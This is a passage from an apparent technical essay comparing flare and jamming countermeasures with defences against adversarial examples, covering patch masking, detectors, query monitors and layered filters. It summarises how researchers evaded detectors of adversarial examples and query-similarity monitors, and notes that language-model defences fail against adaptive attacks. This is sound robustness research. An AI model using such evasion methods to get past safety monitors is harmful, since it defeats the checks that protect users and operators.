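A seeker can also detect a flare by its motion. A flare slows sharply in the airstream, so a seeker that has begun to follow it must suddenly turn at a different rate. That change can trigger the same forward turn, which works best when the seeker views the aircraft from the side. From directly behind or ahead, the aircraft hardly moves across the seeker's view, so a forward turn doesn't separate it from the flare. Designers have since built flares with an aerodynamic shape, or with fins and a small rocket motor, that stay near the aircraft longer.

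### The ratio of two infrared bands

Temperature is harder to disguise. Every warm object radiates over a range of wavelengths, and a hotter object radiates a larger share at short ones. For an ideal radiator at absolute temperature $T$, Planck's law gives the radiance at wavelength $\lambda$ as

$$B(\lambda,T) = \frac{2hc^2}{\lambda^5}\,\frac{1}{e^{hc/\lambda kT}-1}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. Koch (2010), in *Review of Expendable Infrared Countermeasures*, compares a short band from 1.8 to 2.5 micrometres with a longer one from 3.5 to 4.8. He puts the average temperature of an aircraft, as its spectrum suggests, at about 700 kelvin and that of a conventional flare at about 2,000. Adding up Planck's law over each band gives the share of all radiated energy that falls in it.

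| Ideal radiator | Short band | Long band | Long ÷ short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 K (aircraft) | 3.0% | 20.2% | 6.7 |
| 2,000 K (flare) | 23.0% | 9.7% | 0.42 |

Koch's published ratios are 7 to 10 for aircraft and about 0.3 for flares. The calculation comes close to these values, although neither object is an ideal radiator. An aircraft combines hot metal, cooler skin and exhaust gas, and the hot carbon dioxide in the exhaust adds radiation in the long band.

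A seeker that measures both bands can reject anything whose ratio is below, say, 3. A bigger flare of the same material doesn't help the attacker, because it is brighter in both bands by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. A higher J/S made the flare more effective against the simple seeker, but to fool this one the attacker has to change the flare's spectrum.

A decoy at 700 kelvin would have the right ratio, but the total power a surface radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Although a cooler surface emits a larger share of its power in the long band, each square centimetre would still produce only 1/32 as much long-band light as at 2,000 kelvin. The cooler decoy would need 32 times the surface area to match the hotter one in that band, and it would have to fit in the same cartridge.

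Decoy makers have found ways to fake the ratio, but they give up some brightness, reliability or safety. Some use pyrophoric materials, which ignite on contact with air. White writes that these match an aircraft's spectrum better but are typically less bright, and that their output varies with altitude and speed. Others make "spectral" flares, whose combustion gases radiate mostly in the long band, as an engine's exhaust does. Koch reports that the mixtures are very sensitive and that some can sustain a detonation.

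### Size and shape

An imaging seeker has a grid of detectors and can measure the shape of a hot object. A conventional flare looks like nearly a point with a trail behind it, while an aircraft has a nose, wings and one or more engines. Software can reject an object with the wrong outline and keep tracking the one that matches.

However, a seeker can make out an aircraft's outline only at close range. Suppose it has 128 detectors across a view of two degrees. An aircraft 15 metres long covers about 55 of them at 1 kilometre but only five or six at 10 kilometres, too few to show much shape. Decoy makers responded to imaging seekers with packets of pyrophoric wafers, which scatter and burn as a large warm cloud instead of a point.

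### Two-band seekers in simulation

Jackman's doctoral research at Cranfield University gives a rough idea of how much such features help. Chemring Countermeasures, which makes flares, paid for the research and supplied the simulation software. Jackman modelled shoulder-launched missiles from open sources and simulated firing them at a generic fast jet and a generic transport aircraft, each flying straight and level at an altitude of 1 kilometre. Each test consisted of 240 shots, one from each combination of ten distances and 24 directions. A shot counted as a hit if the missile came within 2 metres of the aircraft. The aircraft released flares when the missile was 1.5 kilometres away.

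In his two-band seekers, alternate parts of the reticle let through a main band of 4 to 5 micrometres and a guard band of 2 to 3. The electronics capped each signal at the highest level that the aircraft alone produced, then subtracted the guard-band signal from the main-band signal. A flare emits strongly in the guard band, so this removed most of its signal. Conical scanning, in the table, is a later design that moves the image around the reticle to track more accurately. The ranges for the transport aircraft come from two positions of the flare dispensers.

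| Simulated seeker | Jet with flares escaped | Transport with flares escaped |
|---|---|---|
| One band, spinning reticle | 100% | 100% |
| One band, conical scan | 100% | 100% |
| One band, conical scan, turns forward after sudden brightening | 47% | 48–61% |
| Two bands, spinning reticle | 38% | 45–63% |
| Two bands, conical scan | 34% | 27–33% |

Without flares, the jet escaped 11 per cent of shots from the one-band seeker with conical scanning and 20 per cent from its two-band version. The second band therefore made the missile somewhat less effective when no flares were used, just as robust image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered pictures. It also reduced effectiveness without flares in two of the other three combinations of aircraft and scanning method, but improved it in the third.

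Jackman was surprised to find that a flare with only a quarter of the standard brightness protected the jet best when the missile with the two-band conical-scan seeker approached from directly behind. He thinks this is probably because he had designed the seeker to defeat the standard flare. He also warns that a real two-band seeker would more likely use the ratio of the two bands, which wouldn't depend on brightness in this way. The percentages therefore apply to his models, but the dim flare result suggests a more general problem, that a defence tuned to one known decoy may be weak against others.

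### The Soviet flares of 1987

John Manclark commanded the US Air Force's 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron, which flew Soviet-designed aircraft, from 1985 to 1987. In 2012 he told Bill Sweetman of *Aviation Week* about a test of the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile designed to reject flares. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (The National Interest, 2017) quotes the story at length, and *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) quotes the central part.

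According to Manclark, the CIA gave the squadron a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 lost in Afghanistan, and mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 within four hours. The missile, which had ignored American flares and gone straight for the target, went for the Soviet ones. Manclark recalled that the Soviet flares were "dirty", that no two looked alike, and that they differed from American ones in burn time, intensity and separation. He explained, "We had designed it to reject American flares." He added that the same had happened with other weapons he couldn't discuss.

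This is one officer's recollection, 25 years after the event, and it doesn't include the number of trials or the measurements. The account is plausible, though, and it differs from the adaptive attacks on classifiers in that nothing in it suggests Soviet engineers had studied the AIM-9P. Their flares may have worked simply because they were different. The flares also varied from one to another, perhaps because of loose manufacturing, which would have made them harder to describe with a fixed rule.

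A 2017 incident over Syria is poor evidence about flare rejection, though some writers have described it as a repeat. An American pilot fired an AIM-9X, a much newer Sidewinder with an imaging seeker, at a Syrian Su-22 and missed. The National Interest attributes the miss to the Su-22's flares, but the pilot, quoted in *'A Different Feeling'* (2017), had "no idea what happened to the missile". The War Zone's *Here's The Definitive Account Of The Syrian Su-22 Shoot Down* reports that the pilots' presentation didn't mention flares from the Su-22, and considers a malfunction just as possible.

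A narrow test can mislead attackers too. White describes live firings of the American Redeye missile in the early 1970s at a drone carrying an infrared jammer. The first 17 missiles missed, and the 18th hit after the testers switched the jammer off. The result raised hopes that jammers would work against other missiles with conical scanning. But the wide misses came from an overloaded electronic stage that only Redeye had, and later missiles missed less often and by smaller distances.

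### Trained against one attack, tested on another

Learned classifiers have the same problem as the AIM-9P, but it is easier to measure. In 2021 Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks against one kind of attack each and tested them against several. One attack changed every pixel by up to 8/255, another limited the Euclidean length of the total change to 1, and a third moved pixels to warp the picture slightly. The figures are approximate accuracies under attack.

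| Network trained against | Pixel changes | Limited total length | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 49% | 19% | 5% |
| Warping | under 1% | under 1% | 54% |
| Any change that looks small | 30% | 35% | 46% |

In the first two rows, each network did reasonably well against the attack it was trained on and badly against the others. A person would hardly notice any of these changes, but warping a picture by a fraction of a pixel changes many values near sharp edges by far more than 8/255, so training on the first attack included nothing like it.

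For the last row, the researchers used the internal responses of the network they were training to estimate how different two pictures look, and trained it against any change that this measure rated as small. The network resisted pixel changes less well than one trained specifically against them, but it resisted warping much better. Broader training protected the network against attacks it hadn't seen but gave up some protection against the attack a designer might have expected.

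Defences for language models show the same gap. MetaSecAlign, one of the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, stopped nearly all of a standard set of fixed attacks but hardly any of those designed to beat it. The designed attacks were a harsher test than the Soviet flares because they targeted that particular defence.

Decoy users can exploit the gap without knowing which defence they face. A heat-seeking missile emits nothing that identifies its type, so White recommends releasing several kinds of decoy, together and in succession, in the hope that one falls outside the seeker's rules. An attacker who can see a classifier's answers is usually better off, because he can try many inputs and keep the one that works.

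### Infrared recognition with neural networks

Designers can now let a network choose the features. Much of the published research concerns infrared small-target detection, which means finding objects that cover only a few pixels. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reviews both older methods and deep networks. A common older method treats the background as a smooth, repetitive pattern and picks out the few pixels that don't fit. This is a sensible way to find a distant aircraft against the sky, but it also picks out flares and can't distinguish them from aircraft.

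*CCDNet* (2026) addresses faint targets that blend into the background and distractors that look like targets. It draws on research into camouflaged objects and uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar things alike and different things differently. Its examples of uses for infrared detection include traffic management, wilderness rescue and searches at sea. Nobody designs the distractors in those settings, but a flare maker can buy the same camera and adjust the flare until the detector accepts it as a target.

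A network that separates aircraft from flares would also need many examples of both. White notes that live firings are rare because they are expensive, and that simulations are only as good as their validation against reality. A network trained on simulated flares could learn the peculiarities of the simulation, much as the AIM-9P's designers apparently built the peculiarities of American flares into the missile. Nobody might notice, because nobody would have written the network's rule down.

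Learned infrared detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) made small changes to the target's region of infrared images. The network no longer detected the targets, although an expert could still recognise them. The experiment shows that the network relied on fragile patterns. It leaves open whether an aircraft could exploit them in flight, because the researchers edited the image files directly and a pilot can't set individual pixels in a missile's camera.

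In 2021 Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University demonstrated a physical attack on thermal cameras. They mounted small light bulbs on a board, in a pattern calculated to hide the person holding it from a network that detects pedestrians. In simulation the pattern cut average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false detections, by 64 per cent. A blank board of the same size cut it by 30 per cent because it covered part of the person. With a real board the figures were 34 and 15 per cent, so the attack lost about half its effect but still reduced the score more than twice as much as a blank board. The group later made heat-insulating clothing that worked from several angles.

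### Features that are expensive to fake

The history of flares suggests choosing features that the expected attacker would find hard to imitate. How hard a feature is to imitate depends partly on the attacker's limits. A warm surface 32 times as large would be fairly easy to provide with a balloon on the ground, but very hard to fit in a flare cartridge. Imitation also gets easier as technology improves. The two-band ratio was an excellent feature until chemists learned to make flares with the right spectrum, and it is still useful where those flares are scarce or too dim.

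The feature must also be one that the target can't easily lose. A seeker that accepted only objects with a certain paint pattern would reject every flare, but a crew could repaint the aircraft. Hot exhaust is much harder to lose, because a jet has to burn fuel to fly. White writes that suppressing an aircraft's infrared signature helps but can rarely prevent detection altogether.

Ordinary training ignores both conditions, so the earlier cat-and-dog classifier relied mostly on the measurement that was easier to shift. The pedestrian detector seems to have learned something similar. A thermal camera does make the attack a little harder, since a printed pattern at an even temperature hardly shows up and the attacker needs bulbs or insulation instead. But bulbs are cheap, and they easily disturbed the network's features.

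Adversarial training effectively adds information about how difficult each change is for an attacker. The perturbation budget treats some changes as effortless and all others as impossible, so the network learns to avoid features that the permitted changes can alter. This works only as far as the budget matches what attackers can actually do, and a network trained against pixel changes can still be fooled by other kinds of change. For a flare, an engineer can use physics to work out much of the surface area, temperature and cartridge space needed to imitate an aircraft. Nobody has a comparable account of how difficult each possible change to a photograph would be.

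A designer could use physics to restrict the network's input, for example by giving it the calibrated ratio of two bands and an object's measured motion instead of raw pixels. The network then couldn't rely on faint pixel patterns, but it would also lose whatever accuracy they had provided. An attacker who could fake the chosen measurements would still get through.

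## Detecting interference and cutting it out

Some heat-seeking missiles briefly stop tracking when the light they receive suddenly brightens, because ignoring a second of bad data does less harm than following a flare. Radio and radar engineers go further and try to identify which part of the received signal contains the jamming, then discard that part.

### Erasures and errors

Knowing which symbols a jammer hit helps a receiver recover the message, because it can treat those symbols as erasures and ignore them. If an error-correcting code has minimum distance $d$, any two of its codewords differ in at least $d$ positions. After the receiver ignores up to $d-1$ symbols, any two codewords still differ in at least one of the remaining positions, so only one codeword fits.

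A receiver that doesn't know where the damage is has to pick the codeword closest to what arrived. With $t$ wrong symbols, the true codeword is $t$ positions away and another may be only $d-t$ away, so the choice is safe only if $t$ is less than half of $d$. A code can cope with $s$ erasures and $t$ unlocated errors together if

$$s + 2t \le d - 1$$

An error in an unknown position therefore uses up twice as much of the code as an erasure.

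The link that sends each bit on nine hops has $d = 9$, so it can correct eight erasures but only four errors. Suppose a jammer covers a fifth of the band and makes every hop it hits give a random bit. A majority vote then gets about 9 bits in 10,000 wrong. A receiver that detects and ignores the jammed hops has to guess only when all nine are jammed, so it gets about one bit in four million wrong. It can often detect a jammed hop because there is strong energy at both tones, whereas a genuine bit has energy at only one.

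### Blanking and nulling a jammer

A radar antenna is most sensitive along its main beam, but it also picks up signals from other directions, more weakly, through its sidelobes. A jammer's signal is so much stronger than an echo that it can interfere even through a sidelobe. Sidelobe blanking uses a small auxiliary antenna that is more sensitive than the main antenna's sidelobes but less sensitive than its main beam. If a signal is stronger in the auxiliary channel than in the main one, it must have come through a sidelobe, so the radar ignores its input for that moment. This works well against short false pulses, but continuous noise would make the radar blank itself all the time.

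Against continuous jamming, the receiver can subtract instead. Two antennas receive different mixtures of the wanted signal $S$ and the jamming $J$:

$$R_1 = h_{S1}S + h_{J1}J, \qquad R_2 = h_{S2}S + h_{J2}J$$

Each $h$ is a complex number that records how strongly, and with what phase, a transmission reaches an antenna. The receiver multiplies $R_2$ by $p = h_{J1}/h_{J2}$ and subtracts the result from $R_1$:

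$$R_1 - pR_2 = (h_{S1} - p\,h_{S2})\,S$$

The jamming disappears, whatever its waveform. The receiver only needs the ratio $p$, which in open country depends mainly on the jammer's direction. The two antennas together now have a null, a direction from which they receive nothing.

An array of $M$ antennas has $M$ adjustable weights, and each null imposes one linear equation on them. $M-1$ equations still leave a solution in which some weights aren't zero. With jammers in $M$ different directions, the only solution is generally to set every weight to zero, which amounts to switching the array off. Seven antennas can therefore null at most six jammers.

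*Towards an AI-Driven Universal Anti-Jamming Solution with Convolutional Interference Cancellation Network* (Nguyen, 2022) describes a two-antenna receiver in which a neural network estimates the phase of $p$ from the raw signal. The receiver got as few as one bit in a million wrong with a jammer 18 dB (63 times) stronger than the sender. The phase estimate has to be accurate, because an error of 1.8 degrees leaves a thousandth of the jammer's power if both antennas receive the jammer equally strongly.

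Subtraction also removes some of the wanted signal. If the sender's phase difference between the antennas is within 10 degrees of the jammer's, the subtraction leaves at most about 3 per cent of the signal power that one antenna would have received. If the phase differences are equal, it leaves none. The receiver can also cancel the wrong transmission. The network estimates a phase for each transmission, and Nguyen warns that the two are hard to tell apart when the jammer imitates the sender's modulation.

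### Covering a patch without knowing where it is

An adversarial patch occupies only one region of a picture, so a defender can cover each region in turn, even though a camera has no auxiliary channel in which the patch looks stronger than the rest of the scene. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turned this into a certified defence, meaning that for many pictures the defender can prove that no patch up to a stated size will change the answer.

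The masks have to overlap enough that one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks are $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, a mask width of $p + s - 1$ is enough. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch, which takes up 2 per cent of the area, the standard version uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. Each is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8 per cent of the picture. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

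1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If all of these doubly masked pictures also give the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

If the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself, no patch of the assumed size can produce a wrong answer. One of the masks covers the patch, and the network answers correctly under that mask, so the answers in step 1 can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority answer can't pass step 2, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the right answer, which breaks the agreement. Step 3 could return a wrong majority only if the right answer were in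 the minority, but then the mask that covers the patch would have passed step 2. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network and the masks.

The picture must therefore contain enough information to survive two erasures. If the defender knew where the patch was, surviving one would be enough.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a network that labels 84.8 per cent of photographs correctly without a defence. With PatchCleanser, the network labelled 83.9 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and they could certify 62.1 per cent of photographs against a patch covering 2 per cent of the pixels. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent for a patch 64 pixels wide, and to 20.5 per cent for one 112 pixels wide, which fills a quarter of the picture.

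The defence hardly affects ordinary accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once and processes small regions separately, so a patch can corrupt only some of its outputs. The masks then cover groups of these outputs, and only the second part has to run again for each mask. The table gives the paper's measurements on one graphics card for a 2 per cent patch. Its PatchCleanser figures are slightly lower than the original ones because it used less training data.

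| Defence | Correct, unaltered | Certified | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, split halfway | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

A designer can thus have certified protection at almost no cost in speed, but it covers fewer than half the pictures.

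*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5 per cent certified accuracy for the same patch size with a single round of masks. That figure isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's, because the paper's four theorems concern where to put the masks so that six of them cover any patch, and don't show that the voting rule then picks the right answer. When the answers disagree, the rule returns one that appears exactly six times, if there is one, and otherwise the majority. An attacker could aim to leave one extra masked picture with the right answer, so that it appears seven times and the rule could return a wrong majority. It also isn't clear that the single round takes less computation. By the paper's formula, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 1,176 masks, whereas PatchCleanser never needs more than 666 combinations.

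PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean picture with a known label. A designer can use it to estimate how the system should perform on average, but not to decide whether to trust the answer for a new picture that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can certify such pictures by combining up to four masks, assuming that each picture contains at most one patch. On ImageNet pictures attacked with a 16-pixel patch, it gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1 per cent of those that fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE can't certify any of them. *MRCert* took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, about 2.4 seconds each.

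### Signs with everything in the middle

Road signs, the usual example of a target for adversarial stickers, are hard to protect by masking. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tried PatchCleanser on German signs in 43 classes. With normally trained networks, they could certify only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of the pictures. A single mask can hide the symbol in the middle of a sign, and the speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. On signs with real adversarial patches, the defence even lowered the better network's accuracy, from 76.6 to 74.6 per cent.

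They then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. This raised certified accuracy to between 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, and the better network's accuracy on patched signs to 85.7 per cent. The proof still holds because the masks and the voting did not change. The 85.7 per cent figure is less certain because the attack targeted the undefended network and all the patches were digital.

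Training can teach a network to use whatever the masks leave visible, but a speed-limit sign has nearly all its information in one place, like a message sent on a single frequency hop.

### Interference from every side

Nulling and masking work only when the interference occupies a small part of what the receiver takes in. Six jammers in different directions use up all the nulls of a seven-antenna array. Even one jammer can use up several if hills and buildings also reflect its signal to the array.

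Masking becomes impractical as the number of patches grows. To certify a picture against $K$ patches, PatchCleanser has to check every combination of $2K$ masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations for one patch and 82,251 for two. PatchCleanser also certifies fewer pictures when there are more patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues could certify 63.2 per cent against one patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, but only 45.8 per cent against two patches of 1 per cent each. Zhou and colleagues report that neither of the two earlier defences they tested could certify any picture against two patches 48 pixels wide, which together cover about 9 per cent of the area.

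Masking does not work against a perturbation that changes every pixel slightly. A mask that hides 8 per cent of the picture removes about 8 per cent of the perturbation's energy, a reduction of 0.4 dB. The proof does not apply because it assumes that at least one mask leaves a clean picture, and here none does.

### Ten detectors

If the defender can't remove a perturbation, the system might still detect it and refuse to answer. This turns deception into denial, because the attacker can't make the system report something false but can still trigger the alarm on every picture and make it as useless as a jammed radar. Refusing to answer is a real gain when a person can take over, but helps less in a driverless car.

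*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. An attacker who targeted the detector could beat any of the ten.

Their basic method was to combine the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as one more category, and search for the smallest change that produced the wrong category they wanted without triggering the detector. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but it caught none of the combined attacks, which needed changes only 10 per cent larger. Another relied on the assumption that adversarial pictures produce untypical values in the network's last layers. On CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of the altered pictures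 produced more typical values than the originals.

The most successful detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged the input if the answers varied. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95 per cent of inputs from attacks designed without knowledge of it and 60 per cent from the first attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then looked for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, much as in expectation over transformation, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The changes had to be five times as large, or 14 dB stronger, but people still couldn't see them.

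Detectors for language models have done no better against determined attackers, as the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed.

### What a detector implies about a classifier

A detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts and correctly labels the original picture and, for any change up to that size, either gives the right label or rejects the picture. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$.

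The classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if the detector accepts the picture. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches for any picture within $\varepsilon/2$ that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the original picture, which the detector accepts, is within $\varepsilon/2$. The picture it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label to a picture it accepts.

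Error-correcting codes follow the same rule, a parallel Tramèr draws. A code with minimum distance $d$ can detect $d-1$ errors, because that many can't turn one codeword into another, but it can correct only half as many. The theorem also works in reverse, because a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can serve as a detector at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting every picture within $\varepsilon/2$ of a different answer. Ignoring computing time, a classifier that may refuse to answer can therefore handle changes twice as large as one that must always answer, a difference of 6 dB in power.

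Computing time matters in practice, since nobody knows a fast way to do the search for a deep network. But Tramèr points out that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation, so a detector that implies an extraordinary classifier deserves suspicion. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied such a classifier. One paper's results implied 75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of length 2.9. By the theorem, that gives a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy against changes of length 1.45, when the best classifier at the time reached 30 per cent.

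The check is easy to update from RobustBench, where the best CIFAR-10 classifier in July 2026 had 75.3 per cent accuracy at 8/255. A detector claimed to have higher accuracy than this at 16/255 therefore implies a classifier more accurate at 8/255 than any listed there.

The figures for certified defences can't be wrong in this way, and they fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39 per cent at 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255.

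The theorem doesn't cover patches, because patch area isn't a distance in the sense it requires. Two pictures that each differ from the original by one patch may differ from each other by two separate patches, which a single patch of twice the area can't reproduce. A factor of two still appears in the number of masks, because the network has to be right under every mask on its own to detect a patch, and under every pair of masks to recover the answer. On ImageNet, a detection-only version could certify up to 74.3 per cent of pictures, compared with PatchCleanser's 62 per cent, but with more false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues set it to be as accurate as PatchCleanser on unaltered pictures, it could certify only about 60 per cent.

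### Rejecting doubtful radio signals

*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) describes neural rejection, which lets an eavesdropper's network for identifying modulation reject signals it is unsure of. A second classifier takes the network's last internal outputs and scores how closely they resemble stored examples of each modulation scheme. If the best score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal. The technique relies on the observation that a crafted perturbation grows relative to the signal as it passes through the network's layers, much more than random noise of the same power does.

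The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 per cent of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. They also trained the network with added noise and with labels that were slightly less than certain. They estimated that these two steps raised the smallest effective perturbation by nearly half, or about 3.4 dB. The complete system withstood both noise jamming and crafted perturbations better than an undefended network.

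The attacker knew about the rejection stage and used the gradient of its scores, but took only one step. The detectors that failed in 2017 had also done well against one-step attacks, so this defense should be tested against a stronger attack.

### What exposure costs the attacker

Detection can also put the attacker at risk. A jammer has to transmit, and anyone who receives the transmission can measure its direction. Some radar-guided missiles have a home-on-jam mode, in which they stop tracking the aircraft's echo and steer towards the much stronger jamming signal. The missile measures the jammer's direction but not its distance. Direction is usually enough to reach the jammer, and a more powerful jammer is easier to follow. Crews can reduce this risk by towing the transmitter on a cable behind the aircraft, or by having two aircraft take turns jamming.

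A sticker on a road sign emits no signal for the defender to trace, and whoever put it there may have left weeks ago. An attacker who computes a perturbation on his own machine is just as hard to trace. He is exposed mainly when he queries the model he is attacking, because searching for an adversarial example usually means sending a long series of nearly identical inputs.

In 2019 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed that a service compare each query with earlier ones from the same account and close the account if too many were alike. An attacker can evade this check by spreading queries over many accounts, so Blacklight, published by Huiying Li and colleagues in 2022, compares short fingerprints of queries from all users. In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues showed how to evade such monitors. Their attack sends test queries to find out how similar two inputs can be before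 the monitor reacts, then makes its later queries just different enough to avoid detection. This raised the attack's success rate against recent monitors from almost zero to almost 100 per cent on several datasets.

A closed account is a much smaller loss to an attacker than an aircraft, especially if a new account is free. A service can increase the loss by charging for queries or checking customers' identities. A penalty for each attempt would also make randomizing the classifier more useful, as in the game that Pinot and colleagues studied.

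## Whether layers of defence add up

No single defence stops every attack, so engineers use several together. In a military radio, they can calculate the combined effect in advance because each layer weakens the jamming by a roughly known factor and the factors multiply.

### Adding decibels

The Joint Tactical Information Distribution System (JTIDS) is a radio terminal for Link 16, the network over which NATO aircraft and ships exchange positions and orders. Scholtz notes that it uses time hopping, frequency hopping and direct sequence at once. According to SigIDWiki's *Link 16*, it changes frequency every 13 microseconds, choosing among 51 frequencies, and sends each symbol as 32 chips. Lekkakos (2008), in *Performance Analysis of a Link-16/JTIDS Compatible Waveform Transmitted Over a Channel*, adds that each symbol carries five bits and that an error-correcting code turns every 15 symbols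 of data into 31.

Suppose the receiver also has an antenna array that steers a null at the jammer and cuts its power by a factor of 100. Leaving out time hopping, whose value depends on how the jammer times its transmissions, the gains are:

| Layer | Property of the jamming it acts on | Factor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna null | Direction | 100 | 20 dB |
| Frequency hopping | Frequency | 51 | 17 dB |
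| Direct sequence | Match with the chips | 32 | 15 dB |
| All three | | 163,200 | 52 dB |

The factors multiply because each layer acts on the jamming the others let through. The layers act on different properties, so the jammer can't defeat two of them with one move. If he flies into the line between the two stations, the array can no longer suppress him without losing the signal, but he still doesn't know the next frequency. In open country, the array's null alone forces him to come within a tenth of the distance, say from 100 kilometres to 10, because received power falls with the square of distance.

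The sum overstates the protection against a jammer who concentrates his power well. Hopping provides 17 dB only if he spreads his power over all 51 frequencies. The error-correcting code can repair up to 8 wrong symbols out of 31. If each symbol is sent on a separate hop, a jammer who concentrates on 15 frequencies ruins slightly more than half of the codewords. Against him, hopping provides about 12 dB, and the three layers together provide about 47 dB. Without the code, hopping would provide much less.

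In principle the same code could fill in 16 erasures, but Lekkakos analysed a proposed alternative to the JTIDS signal and found no significant advantage in treating doubtful symbols as erasures.

### Where the sum breaks down

A receiver amplifies and digitises the incoming signal before it removes the spreading and decodes the message. Jamming strong enough to drive the amplifier to its maximum output largely wipes out the much weaker signal there, so the later layers can recover little of it. A null formed ahead of the amplifier prevents this. But many arrays compute their nulls digitally, with an amplifier and an analogue-to-digital converter behind every antenna, and strong jamming can overload those too.

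The layers can also depend on the same secret. If one key generates the hopping pattern, the chips and the timing, an enemy who obtains it defeats all three.

Ghashghai's RAND study for the US Air Force, *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations* (2004), recommends combining several methods but warns that they affect one another. Narrowing the main beam may strengthen the sidelobes. More transmitter power overcomes jamming but makes the aircraft easier to detect, and spreading the signal reduces the data rate. The Common Data Link, which carries sensor data from aircraft, drops from 274 to 10 megabits per second to withstand jamming. At the same transmitter power, each bit then has 27 times as much energy (14 dB), but the link loses 96 per cent of its capacity.

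### Three filters that each stop 90 per cent

Designers of machine-learning systems usually describe a layer by the share of attacks it stops. Suppose a system has three filters, A, B and C, and each stops 90 per cent of attacks. The share that gets through all of them is

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)$$

where $P(A)$ is the chance that A fails, and $P(B\mid A)$ is the chance that B fails on an attack that has already got past A. If the failures are independent, each term is 0.1 and only 0.1 per cent of attacks get through. If all three filters miss the same attacks, the last two terms are 1 and 10 per cent get through. In between, if an attack that has passed one filter has an even chance at each of the others, the figure is 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the independent estimate.

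Even a defence that lets through only 0.1 per cent of attempts is not much protection against an attacker who can keep trying. With a thousand independent attempts, he has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

The percentages also depend on which attacks somebody chose to test, whereas a decibel figure says how much more power the attacker needs. Converting the filters to decibels shows another difference from radio. Picture three detectors of adversarial examples, each of which the attacker can evade by moving the input a distance $d$ in that detector's own direction. If the three directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of the shortest perturbation that evades them all:

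$$\sqrt{d^2 + d^2 + d^2} = \sqrt{3}\,d$$

Evading three such detectors takes three times the power needed to evade one, or 4.8 dB more, however strong the detectors are. Three radio layers that each add 15 dB give 45 dB together, but three 15 dB detectors give only about 20, or 15 if their directions coincide. The power needed rises faster only when evading one detector tends to set off another. Real detectors aren't this simple, but the calculation explains why combining even quite different ones may add little protection.

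### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defences against an attacker who knew all the details. Feature squeezing classifies a picture three times, once unaltered, once with fewer colour levels and once after smoothing, and rejects it if the answers differ too much. The "specialists+1" system takes a vote between one general classifier and many specialists, some of them trained on digits that attacks often confuse. The third combination, built for the study, used three unrelated detectors and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it.

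They measured the average length of the perturbation that the attack needed. Converted into power, and compared with an undefended network, the results are:

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
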